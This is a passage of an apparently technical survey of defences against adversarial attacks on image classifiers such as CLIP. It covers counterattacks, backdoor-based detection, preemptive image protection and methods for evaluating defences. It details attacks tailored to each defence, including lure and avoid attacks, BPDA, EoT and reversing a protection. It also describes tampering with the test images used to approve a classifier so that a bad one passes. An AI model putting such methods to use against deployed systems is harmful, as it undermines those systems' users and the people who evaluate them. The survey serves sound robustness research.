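| PGD with a budget of 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD with a budget of 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without using labels | 37.51% |
| PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

These numbers can be very misleading. In the second row, the attacker's budget is 127.5/255, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier could then exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The measured robust accuracy was still 98.25%, because the standard attack doesn't search for images that would fool the defence.

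The attacks in the last three rows also use a budget of 4/255 and require no knowledge of the defence. An attacker could choose one by chance, so 35% is a fairer figure than 81%, even before anyone designs an attack for this method.

### Counterattacking two views of the image

Kim and Um published their defence in June 2026. It makes one altered copy of the image and runs a four-step counterattack with a budget of 8/255 on both the original and the copy. It then averages their similarities to each class phrase. The defence scales each counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how far that view's embedding drifts under a further random alteration:

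weight = sigmoid( (drift − 0.7) / 0.01 )

Unlike in the original method, more drift leads to a stronger counterattack. The weighting, which Kim and Um call soft, is close to a step function, with the weight rising from 0.12 at a drift of 0.68 to 0.88 at 0.72.

The defence reached 45.2% robust accuracy on ten datasets under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 6.8% for the original counterattack. Its clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's 58.9%. Replacing its drift measure with the original noise-based measure lowered accuracy by 37.7 points.

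Rotations and shifts matter much more than the other alterations. Removing them cut robust accuracy to 6.0%, while removing colour changes, noise or blurring lowered it by at most 2.9 points. Su and Balogh found the same pattern in a test on five datasets, where their defence scored 76.63% with flips and rotations but 2.74% with colour changes alone. Standard PGD perturbations depend on exact pixel positions, and an attacker can remove that dependence by optimising over rotated copies.

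### Detecting attacks with a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden change to a network that makes it respond in a set way to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but in *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used one to detect attacked images.

They first measured how PGD shifts the activations in one layer of CLIP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. From this shift they kept only directions in which clean images produce little activity, which gave a trigger direction t. They also chose an output direction y that clean images rarely use. They then changed the layer's weights W in a single calculation:

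new W = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

An activation equal to t now adds y to the layer's output, while one at right angles to t adds nothing. For example, if t is (1, 2) and y is (10, 0), the activation (1, 2) adds (10, 0) and (2, −1) adds (0, 0). A large output along y therefore suggests an attack. The detection threshold flags 5% of clean images in the calibration set.

The defence alters only flagged images. It takes two steps away from the current embedding, as in the original counterattack, and one step towards the activations typical of clean images. It processes a clean image in 3.75 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.37 for undefended CLIP and 33.24 for the original counterattack.

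On 16 datasets, with a budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Most of the gain depends on the original idea of stepping away from the current embedding. Without those two steps, but with the step towards clean activations, robust accuracy was only 22.3%.

The defence does much worse against a stronger attack with a larger budget. On general object datasets, it scored 57.2% under PGD at 4/255 but 35.3% under AutoAttack. On scenes, it scored 22.4% and 8.2%, respectively.

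### Attacks designed for these defences

Xing and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows about the counterattack might break it. Their appendix describes how. The attacker simulates one step of the defence and chooses the image that maximises the loss after that step:

L( f( x + δ₀ + η × ∇‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖ ), correct label )

Here η is the size of the simulated step. The expression already contains a gradient, so differentiating it exactly requires second derivatives, which ordinary software can compute. The appendix does not include accuracy under this attack.

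Su and Balogh tested two attacks of this kind on both their own defence and the original counterattack. Each attack replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth function so that PGD can follow its gradient:

- The lure attack encourages the defence to switch on and maximises the loss after the correction.
- The avoid attack tries to keep the defence switched off and maximises undefended CLIP's loss.

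The first two rows below are averages over six datasets, recalculated because the printed averages contain small errors. The other rows come from tests by Kim and Um on ten datasets and by Wang and colleagues on ImageNet.

| Defence | Budget | Standard PGD | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original counterattack | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% (lure), 2.4% (avoid) |
| Embedding correction | 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% (lure), 24.6% (avoid) |
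| Two views | 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Backdoor probe | 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |

In the adaptive test, the original counterattack loses nearly all its robustness, and the embedding correction loses about nine-tenths. Su and Balogh describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial and count the longer attack time as a further advantage. But the attack takes only 0.65 seconds per image, so the time would deter few attackers. The original counterattack's loss may be exaggerated, because Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for this test, half the usual size. If they also used that budget in the defence itself, the weaker counterattack would recover fewer images.

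The avoid attack does less damage because its aims conflict. Raising the loss of the correct class pushes the embedding in one consistent direction, which activates the correction.

The last two rows give only upper limits on robustness, so their smaller losses do not show that those defences are stronger. Kim and Um's attack runs the full defence but, when computing gradients, uses BPDA to treat the defence as if it left the image unchanged, which may be a poor approximation for a counterattack. Wang and colleagues' attack is designed to fool the edited model while keeping the detector's response low, but it doesn't simulate the correction that follows detection, and it uses only 10 steps and a quarter of the budget.

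### Why the baselines disagree

These papers are hard to compare because they report very different results for the same defence. Under 10-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, the anti-adversary layer scores 12.39% on CIFAR-10 in Xing and colleagues' tests and 78.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The second figure is higher partly because it comes from a larger version of CLIP. The ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 versions divide the image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, while ViT-L/14 is a bigger network with even smaller patches.

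| Tests and version of CLIP | Undefended | Anti-adversary layer | Hedge Defense | Original counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 0.74% | 12.39% | 17.22% | 28.75% |
| Wang and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 0.6% | 41.8% | 4.2% | 43.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 0.5% | 63.5% | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 1.1% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 18.4% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, using the larger network nearly doubles the layer's score but more than halves the counterattack's. Changing the network can therefore reverse the ranking of two defences. But the layer's score also differs by a factor of more than three between the first two rows, which use the same version of CLIP.

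The size of the layer's change to each pixel probably explains some of this. Xing and colleagues limited it to 4/255. Wang and colleagues state that they kept each baseline's original settings, which for this layer allow a change of up to 0.3, about 19 times as large.

The layer's benefit is surprising because it strengthens whatever label the model already gives, and undefended CLIP gets about 99% of these attacked images wrong. Xing and colleagues' version raises only the similarity to the predicted class, so another class's similarity can rise faster and change the label by accident. A push 19 times as large could also overshoot into another class. The 78.5% score may also arise because the attack ran against the defended model, where the layer can make the gradients less useful to the attack. In that case, the score would partly reflect a weakened attack.

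Some differences between the papers' results appear even without an attack or a defence. On photographs of car models, undefended ViT-B/32 has a clean accuracy of 52.02% in Xing and colleagues' tests and 59.9% in Wang and colleagues'. On satellite images, the figures are 42.59% and 34.2%, and Kim and Um report 29.5%. Differences in how each team prepares the images, selects the test set and words the class phrases could all contribute.

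Results also depend on the attack and on the defence's settings. On food photographs, with an attack budget of 4/255, the original counterattack scored 17.89% in Xing and colleagues' tests but 3.6% in Kim and Um's. Xing and colleagues used 10 attack steps and raised the number of counterattack steps to five for this budget. Kim and Um used 100 attack steps and the defence's default settings.

Agreement between papers can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues report the same 12.39% for the anti-adversary layer and 17.22% for Hedge Defense as Xing and colleagues, which suggests that they copied the figures instead of repeating the tests. Kim and Um say they took one table's baselines from the earlier paper. A comparison of two of these defences is more reliable when a single paper ran both on the same version of CLIP, with an attack designed for each.

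## Protecting an image before an attacker can change it

Test-time defences receive an image after an attacker may already have changed it, so they cannot trust the classifier's label. Someone who takes a photograph and uploads it has the image while it is still clean, and can move it away from the decision boundary before anyone intercepts it. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) calls such methods pre-attack defences, because they work while images are in storage or on their way to the classifier.

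### Why acting first helps

In the three-feature example, the clean input has a score of 0.4. Suppose the defender and the attacker may each change every feature by 0.15, which moves the score by 0.525. The defender moves the input towards whichever class the classifier predicts.

| Order | Score after the first change | Score after the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, then defender | −0.125 | −0.65 |
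| Defender, then attacker | 0.925 | 0.4 |

A defender who goes first picks the right direction, and the attacker can only push the input back to where it started.

Protecting an image before an attacker can change it helps only if the classifier already has some robustness, usually from adversarial training. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, argue that whoever acts first has a significant advantage, but this isn't true of an ordinary network. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, changed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 on such a network, which had a clean accuracy of 95.41%. Pushing the images away from their correct classes cut accuracy to 0%, and pushing them towards those classes raised it to 100%. Whoever acts last therefore has the advantage on an ordinary network, because a small change can move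 almost any image into a wrong class.

### Making the whole neighbourhood safe

Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, look for a version of the image that keeps its class wherever the attacker moves it within their budget. Their objective has two levels:

minimise over r: [ maximum over a of L(a, ŷ) ], with ‖r − x‖ ≤ δ and ‖a − r‖ ≤ ε

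Here x is the original image, r is the protected version and a is an attacked version of r. The label ŷ is the classifier's prediction for x, since users rarely label their photographs. The defender's budget δ equals the attacker's budget ε in all experiments.

The two-level objective differs from raising the classifier's confidence. Suppose a class covers values from 0.2 to 0.5 of a single feature, its score peaks at 0.45, and the defender and attacker may each move the feature by up to 0.08. An image at 0.44 is vulnerable because the attacker can move it to 0.52. Maximising the score would move the image to 0.45, closer to the boundary. The two-level objective might move it to 0.40, from which the attacker can reach only 0.48.

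Moon and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the defender's budget.
2. Run 20 PGD steps to find a damaging attack on the current version.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, and move the protected image in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Bring the protected image back within δ of the original.
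5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has had 100 updates.

An exact gradient in step 3 would also account for how the attack changes as the protected image moves, which requires second derivatives. Moon and colleagues leave out the second-derivative terms, which are zero for L-infinity attacks because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and which can make the updates unstable for L2 attacks.

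If the worst loss is at most −log(0.5), or about 0.693, class ŷ has a probability of at least 0.5 throughout the attacker's budget. The method reached this threshold on 99.3% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. That is not a proof of safety, because PGD may have missed a worse attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, for adversarially trained networks:

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, protected images |
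|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 90.85% | 71.21% | 83.56% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% |
| ImageNet, L2, 3.0 | 54.99% | 27.58% | 43.32% |

In the first row, protection left clean accuracy unchanged at 86.72%. The method relies on the classifier's prediction, so it also protects the wrong labels the classifier gives the other 13.28% of images.

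Moon and colleagues also trained networks specifically for this defence. The training moves each image towards its correct class, attacks the moved image and then updates the weights. Original images can therefore stay near the boundary, as long as their protected versions do not. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, this training raised clean accuracy to 88.54% and robust accuracy to 82.88%.

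### Protection with a guarantee

Frosio and Kautz replace the PGD approximation with bounds on the logits that hold for every attack within the budget. They then alter the image to raise the lower bound for the correct class above the upper bounds for the others. If they succeed, no attack within the budget can change the label.

The practical version trains a second network, the robustifier, to alter the image in a single pass. Training uses the correct labels, but the finished robustifier needs neither a label nor a prediction from the classifier. It could run on a camera or phone, as long as the attacker cannot tamper with the device. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against attacks of up to 8/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and provably safe.

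| Protection | Defender's budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.40% | 32.89% |
| Robustifier | 8/255 | 46.76% | 38.07% |
| Robustifier and classifier trained together | 8/255 | 49.26% | 40.51% |
| Robustifier and classifier trained together | 32/255 | 64.74% | 57.24% |

The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. Even the best version misclassifies more than a third of clean images, and its budget is four times the attacker's.

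Frosio and Kautz confirmed that the classifier has to be robust to begin with. An ordinary MNIST network misclassified every image under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.3, even when the defender knew the correct labels and could change each pixel by up to 0.4.

### Patches and textures for physical objects

Sometimes a defender controls the object in front of the camera. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) design patches and surface textures that make objects easier for an existing classifier to recognise. To make a patch for tigers, they paste it onto training photographs of tigers at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjust its pixels to lower the classifier's loss. For textures, they render a 3D model of the object in random poses against random backgrounds.

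Their tests used corrupted images, simulations and real objects, but no attacker:

- On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, a patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. The patches had not been designed for these corruptions.
- In a flight simulator, the classifier recognised a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry more often with the new textures, including in snow and fog. A simulated drone also landed more reliably on a pad with an optimised surface.
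- In photographs of four household objects, a printed patch raised accuracy from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, and from 67% to 83% for a model plane. It also helped with a coffee pot (39% to 56%) and an eggnog carton (22% to 44%).

Whoever applies the patch already knows what the object is, so the patch works partly as a label for the classifier. The gains do not mean the classifier has become better at recognising tigers or racing cars.

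Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, tested the same kind of patch against attacks. They placed it as a frame around CIFAR-10 images and then added either a simulated laser beam or an adversarial patch, which is a sticker designed to cause errors. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier:

| Protective patch | No attack | Corruption | Laser beam | Adversarial patch |
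|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 51.51% | 85.65% | 53.51% |
| Designed for ResNet-50 | 99.23% | 78.83% | 96.94% | 74.41% |
| Designed for another network, VGG-16 | 81.07% | 37.15% | 68.54% | 27.47% |

The protective patch helps against both attacks when it is designed for the classifier being used, but a patch designed for another network is worse than no patch. Wang, Yin and colleagues reduced this problem by designing patches for four networks at once. They also printed protective patches and photographed them around three real traffic signs, each with an adversarial patch stuck to it. The classifier recognised the sign in 8 of 27 photographs without a protective patch, 8 with Salman and colleagues' kind of patch, and 17 with Wang, Yin and colleagues' kind.

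Frosio and Kautz also obtained guarantees for designed objects. They adjusted the shapes of 62 printed characters so that a classifier would read them correctly even if an attacker altered the scan. In simulated scans, the share of characters without this guarantee fell from 13.85% to 11.84%, or to 4.20% when they also retrained the classifier. The guarantee does not cover attacks that alter the printed page.

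### Protecting images for an unknown classifier

Someone who posts a photograph online seldom knows which classifier will process it. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called Fast Preemption. It uses one network to choose the label and another, the backbone, to compute gradients. The first should be accurate and the second adversarially trained. Neither has to match the classifier that receives the image.

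The method has two steps. The "forward" step lowers the backbone's loss for the chosen label. The "backward" step computes an attack and applies its opposite, so if the attack would darken a pixel, the defence brightens it. Each step averages the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. Protecting a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 33.92 seconds for Moon and colleagues' method. For an ImageNet image, the times are 0.26 and 37.84 seconds.

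Wang, Chang and colleagues attribute the method's success to combining two different kinds of step, forward and backward. But by their formulas, a single step of either kind makes the same change, because reversing an increase in the loss is the same as decreasing it. Consistent with this, one step of either kind with averaged gradients gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 86.5% accuracy under PGD. Taking both steps raised accuracy under PGD to 88.1%, but the benefit may come simply from taking a second step.

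They tested the protected images on ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that the defender had not used:

| Protection | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Fast Preemption | 94.2% | 78.3% |

The higher clean accuracy suggests that part of the gain comes from better labels. If the labelling network correctly labels an image that the receiving classifier would misclassify, the protection can correct the mistake, which helps users but is separate from resisting attacks.

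The benefit of protection depends heavily on the backbone. In a test with one receiving classifier, the standard backbone's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the classifier's own, and protection with that backbone raised robust accuracy from 60.2% to 78.7%. Two backbones without adversarial training had similarities of about 0.01 or less and raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. Wang, Chang and colleagues found no rule for predicting which robust backbone would work best.

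The method also fails when the classifier receiving the image is not robust. It raised one ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to only 0.4%, or to 0.6% when that same network was also the backbone.

### Undoing the protection

These tests measure the attacker's budget from the protected image, so the final image can differ from the original by up to the sum of the two budgets. In Wang, Chang and colleagues' test, protection of 8/255 cancelled only part of an equal amount of attack. If it had cancelled all of it, accuracy on protected images attacked at 16/255 would have been at least as high as on original images attacked at 8/255, but it was 60.3% compared with 77.1%.

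An attacker who knows about the protection can try to remove it before attacking. Moon and colleagues tested this by running their procedure in reverse to reconstruct the original image. This worked well when the defender had started from the original image, but much less well when the defender had started from a random point near it.

Their results for this attack need care. They counted it as successful only if the final image was within ε of the original, which the attacker never sees, so an image that fooled the classifier but was slightly too far from the original counted as a success for the defence. With L-infinity budgets, accuracy under this attack equalled clean accuracy, so the attacker who knew more appeared to do less damage. The 81.70% from the simpler attack is therefore a better guide on CIFAR-10. With the L2 budget, the reconstruction helped the attacker, cutting accuracy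 from 83.56% to 79.48%.

Wang, Chang and colleagues found a simpler way to reverse the protection. The attacker applies the same defence to the protected image a second time, measures the change and subtracts it from the protected image:

estimated original = 2 × protected image − twice-protected image

Reversing the protection works if the second change resembles the first. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Fast Preemption raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%, and reversing it cut accuracy to 76.2%, removing about four-fifths of the gain. Reversing a two-step version of Moon and colleagues' method cut accuracy from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the level without protection.

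The reversal needs the defender's exact backbone. It had little success with a substitute trained by the attacker, and neither JPEG compression nor a purifier removed the protection. Wang, Chang and colleagues call full access unrealistic, but their experiments use public backbones. An attacker could try each likely one, although finding the right one might take many queries to the classifier. The researchers suggest that defenders train a private backbone, which would make the reversal harder but require adversarial training.

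### Visible changes and wrong labels

Photographers have little use for protection that spoils their pictures. In a study by Wang, Chang and colleagues, 20 participants judged 6 of 100 protected images to be worse than the originals, compared with 20 of 100 images altered by PGD with the same budget. The changes were easiest to see on smooth backgrounds and after sharpening. Larger budgets have more obvious effects, and both Moon and colleagues and Frosio and Kautz describe stronger colours and contrast.

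Acting first also requires the defender to control the image from the start. If an attacker has put a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographs it, the "clean" image already contains the attack, and a defence that relies on the model's prediction will protect the wrong label. Acting first also doesn't stop people who submit their own malicious images, because they would not apply the defence to those images.

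The same technique can also make a bad classifier look good. Tao and colleagues consider someone who secretly alters the images used to approve a classifier before its release. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and its accuracy was 10.21%, no better than guessing. Moving each test image towards its correct class by up to 8/255 raised accuracy to 100%. The accuracy of a small untrained network rose from 8.56% to 99.56%. High accuracy on altered images can therefore come entirely from the alterations, so tests of preemptive protection should not give the defender the correct labels unless real users would have them too.

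## Testing a defence that changes its own inputs

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for classifiers that process every input in the same fixed way. A defence that runs its own optimisation before answering can make such a test fail without becoming any harder to fool. Croce and colleagues recommend six steps for testing one, on top of measuring the static model's robust accuracy:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model to the defended one.
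2. Run attacks that need only scores or only labels.
3. Run a strong gradient attack on the whole defence.
4. Where the gradients are missing or useless, approximate them with BPDA.
5. Where the defence is random, average the gradients with EoT or fix the random draws.
6. Design an attack for this particular defence.

An image counts as robust only if the defended model classifies it correctly under every attack, so adding an attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

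### How gradients vanish while the boundary stays put

Suppose a defence rounds each feature to the nearest 0.01 before running the three-feature classifier. A tiny change to a feature usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the smallest successful L-infinity perturbation only grows from 0.114 to 0.115.

A defence that optimises its input in a loop can have the same effect. For example, a defence might move a feature halfway towards the nearer of two preferred values, 0.3 and 0.7, and repeat this 40 times. Each step multiplies the derivative by 0.5, so after 40 steps it is about 10⁻¹². But an input of 0.49 still ends up near 0.3 and one of 0.51 near 0.7, so an attacker only has to move the feature across 0.5 to change the result.

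In both cases, the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with another way of searching will find them.

### The static model and transfer attacks

The static model needs its own thorough test, because every later figure depends on the comparison with it. One static model that Croce and colleagues tested had appeared 65.40% robust under a 100-step attack, but a stronger version of PGD with two different losses cut that to 7.7%.

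A weak static model is also a poor baseline. The AID-purifier defence raised robust accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 10.5% to 25.0%, but Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training reaches more than 40% on the same data.

The next test is to attack the static model and give the resulting images to the defended one. If the images fool both models equally often, the defence adds nothing against attackers who can obtain the static model. If they fool the defended model less often, the defence may only be disrupting changes tuned to the static model. On CIFAR-10, AID-purifier appeared to raise robust accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% under transferred attacks, but a direct attack lowered it to 43.8%, below the static model's accuracy.

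The tester must also transfer the attacks that failed on the static model, using the altered image with the highest loss. AutoAttack returns the clean image when an attack fails, which inflated the results for Hedge Defense. The effect was larger for a defence that adds a stabilising neural ODE layer to a static model. The static model had 53.9% robust accuracy, while the defended model scored 60.9% with AutoAttack's default output and 52.2% with the high-loss images.

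Another defence can be a better starting point for a transfer attack than the static model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one purifier and tested the resulting images on others that used filtering, compression or diffusion. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Keeping a purifier's details private therefore gives little protection if similar purifiers are public.

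### Attacks that use only scores or labels

The Square attack makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that raise the loss, so it needs the model's scores. RayS needs only the predicted label. Neither attack uses gradients, so both can be run on a defence that isn't differentiable.

If Square does much worse against the defended model than against the undefended one, but RayS does equally well against both, the defence is probably distorting the scores without moving the boundary, as the anti-adversary layer does. If both attacks do worse against the defended model, the boundary may have moved, but randomness is another possible cause. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that both kinds of attack do badly against randomised defences, because the same image can get a different answer each time. Fixing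 the random draws removes this problem.

### Gradients through the whole defence

A white-box attack should differentiate through every step between the attacker's image and the final label. If the defence itself follows gradients, this requires second derivatives. Software often leaves them out by default, so the attack targets a simpler defence than the real one. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that this omission can severely inflate the measured robustness of defences that optimise their inputs.

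Testing a defence with many steps can also exhaust memory, because ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every step to compute the gradient. A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it over many steps, using a network trained to generate images. An energy-based purifier may take 1,500 small steps towards images that its network rates as more natural. When Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, stored all the intermediate results for an energy-based purifier, they ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. They instead saved only the image after each step and recomputed the rest when needed, which doubled the running time but kept memory use constant.

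Attackers use BPDA when a step in the defence has no useful gradient. They run the real defence to get its output, but replace that step with a simple function when computing the gradient. They usually choose the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this substitution restores the saliency map (2, −1, 0.5), and PGD works as before.

If an attack using BPDA succeeds, the adversarial example is genuine, because the tester checks it on the real defence. A failure may only mean that the substitute was a poor match. Du and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 attack steps and a budget of 8/255:

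| Purifier | Robust accuracy with BPDA | Robust accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, a continuous diffusion purifier | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion purifier | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Testing with BPDA alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than 40 points for all three purifiers. A closer substitute for the purifier can take a lot of compute. *Keep It Real*, a 2025 paper on attacking purifiers, used about 2,000 GPU-hours on an attack that trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier.

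### Averaging over randomness

If a defence makes random choices r, its gradient changes from run to run. EoT averages over n runs:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x, r)

Suppose a defence randomly doubles or deletes each of the three features, with equal probability. When it deletes all but c, the gradient is (0, 0, 1), so an attack step changes only c. In one run out of eight, the defence deletes all three features and the gradient is zero. Over many runs, the average gradient returns to (2, −1, 0.5).

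Tramèr and colleagues showed how much averaging over randomness matters when testing ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Against BPDA alone, one version of ME-Net kept 35% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained version kept 50%. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each attack step cut these to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model less robust.

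Randomness also makes the final score depend on how the tester counts errors. If a defence misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of runs, a single run gives the right answer 80% of the time. The chance that ten runs are all correct is 11%, but a majority vote over ten runs is right about 97% of the time, even if ties count as errors. Requiring all ten runs to be correct is appropriate for a spam filter, where an attacker can keep resubmitting the same message. A majority vote is appropriate if the defender runs the purifier ten times for every input.

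Single runs are also unreliable on small samples. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images and measured 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging the model's output over 50 runs narrowed the range to 55.00–58.33%. Evaluations can also underestimate robustness. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy under an earlier attack was 46.88%, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they re-ran that attack and averaged over 50 runs.

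### Designing an attack for the defence

The last step starts with identifying what the defence assumes about attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with an adaptive attack. They bypassed all thirteen with existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

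Many of the original attacks failed because they maximised the wrong quantity. One defence had a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave it a low score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the scores of the wrong classes' detectors without focusing on the predicted class's detector, which wasted much of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, their attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

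Another of the thirteen defences, published in 2019, detects attacked images by measuring how hard they are to attack again. It makes two checks:

- The prediction should barely change when the detector adds random noise. Images that an attacker has only just pushed across the boundary tend to fail this check.
- An attack on the image should reach another class within a set number of steps. Images that an attacker has pushed deep into the wrong class tend to fail this one.

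An ordinary network's prediction on a clean image usually stays the same under random noise but changes under a deliberate attack. A detector that tests for these two properties works only if attacked images cannot have both.

The wrong class can contain many images that are very stable under random noise but close to the decision boundary, because noise rarely points towards the boundary. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 features of equal weight w. Noise with a standard deviation of σ per feature typically shifts the score by √3072 × wσ, or about 55wσ, while an attacker who changes every feature by σ in the same direction shifts it by 3,072wσ. If an image's score is eight typical noise shifts from the boundary, noise is very unlikely to move it across, but an attacker can do so by changing each feature by only 0.14σ.

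Tramèr and colleagues started with an image that the network confidently misclassified and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without the detector flagging any images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%.

The step count was also a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary. The detector's version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the gradient's size, which can be below 10⁻⁵ when the network is confident and close to 1 when two classes nearly tie. A high count could therefore mean high confidence rather than a distant boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

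### Warning signs

Some results should make a tester suspect the attack before crediting the defence:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step one. Extra steps should help, so the later gradients are probably misleading.
- An adaptive attack does worse than one that ignores the defence. This happened in the original tests of AID-purifier and of contrastive purification, which adjusts an image until altered copies of it resemble each other more than they resemble other images.
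- Attacks transferred from an unrelated model work better than those from the static model. The static model that fell from 65.40% to 7.7% had shown this sign.
- Two standard losses give very different results. In the step-counting detector's original tests, one loss succeeded 8.5% of the time and another more than 32%. Tramèr and colleagues usually see gaps of a few points, and they traced this one to the missing sign.
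- The version of AutoAttack for random models does worse than the standard version. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that DiffPure's designers had seen this in some of their tests.

Faulty code can produce several of these warning signs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets among the causes of misleading results, and ranks existing attack implementations under identical conditions. Using an implementation that others have checked avoids mistakes like the missing sign.

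### Nine defences under one set of rules

Croce and colleagues applied these methods to nine test-time defences, some of which change the input and others the model. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and all its weights but cannot predict its random draws. Most tests used CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The strongest attack varied by defence.

| Defence | Running time compared with static model | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Static model |
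|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| One step guided by a discriminator | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Correcting internal activations (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Score-based purification | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
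| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers had overestimated robust accuracy, and for four of the defences the re-tested figure was less than half the reported one. Five defences used an adversarially trained static model, but none improved on it and four made it slightly worse. A defence that takes 518 times as long to run would turn a 10-millisecond prediction into one that takes more than five seconds.

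Self-supervised purification assumes that a network should give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. The defence searches for a small change to the input that makes these outputs agree. It runs five PGD steps at each of eleven budgets and keeps the result with the least disagreement. The reported 51.02% came from one-step attacks on the static model, which were often stronger than PGD in the original tests.

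Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with a variant of BPDA. They averaged the gradients at the images the purifier produced along the way, instead of using only the gradient at the final one. This pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong class. After 1,000 iterations, robust accuracy was 3.7%.

Score-based purification uses "score" in a different sense, to mean a network's estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more natural. The defence adds noise to ten copies of the input, cleans each copy in ten steps and averages the resulting probabilities. Its designers tested it with BPDA and EoT, treating the cleaning steps as the identity function. BPDA was unnecessary because those steps are ordinary passes through a network, so their gradients can be computed directly. Croce and colleagues did this, averaged the gradients over 200 random draws and measured a robust accuracy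 of 33.7%.

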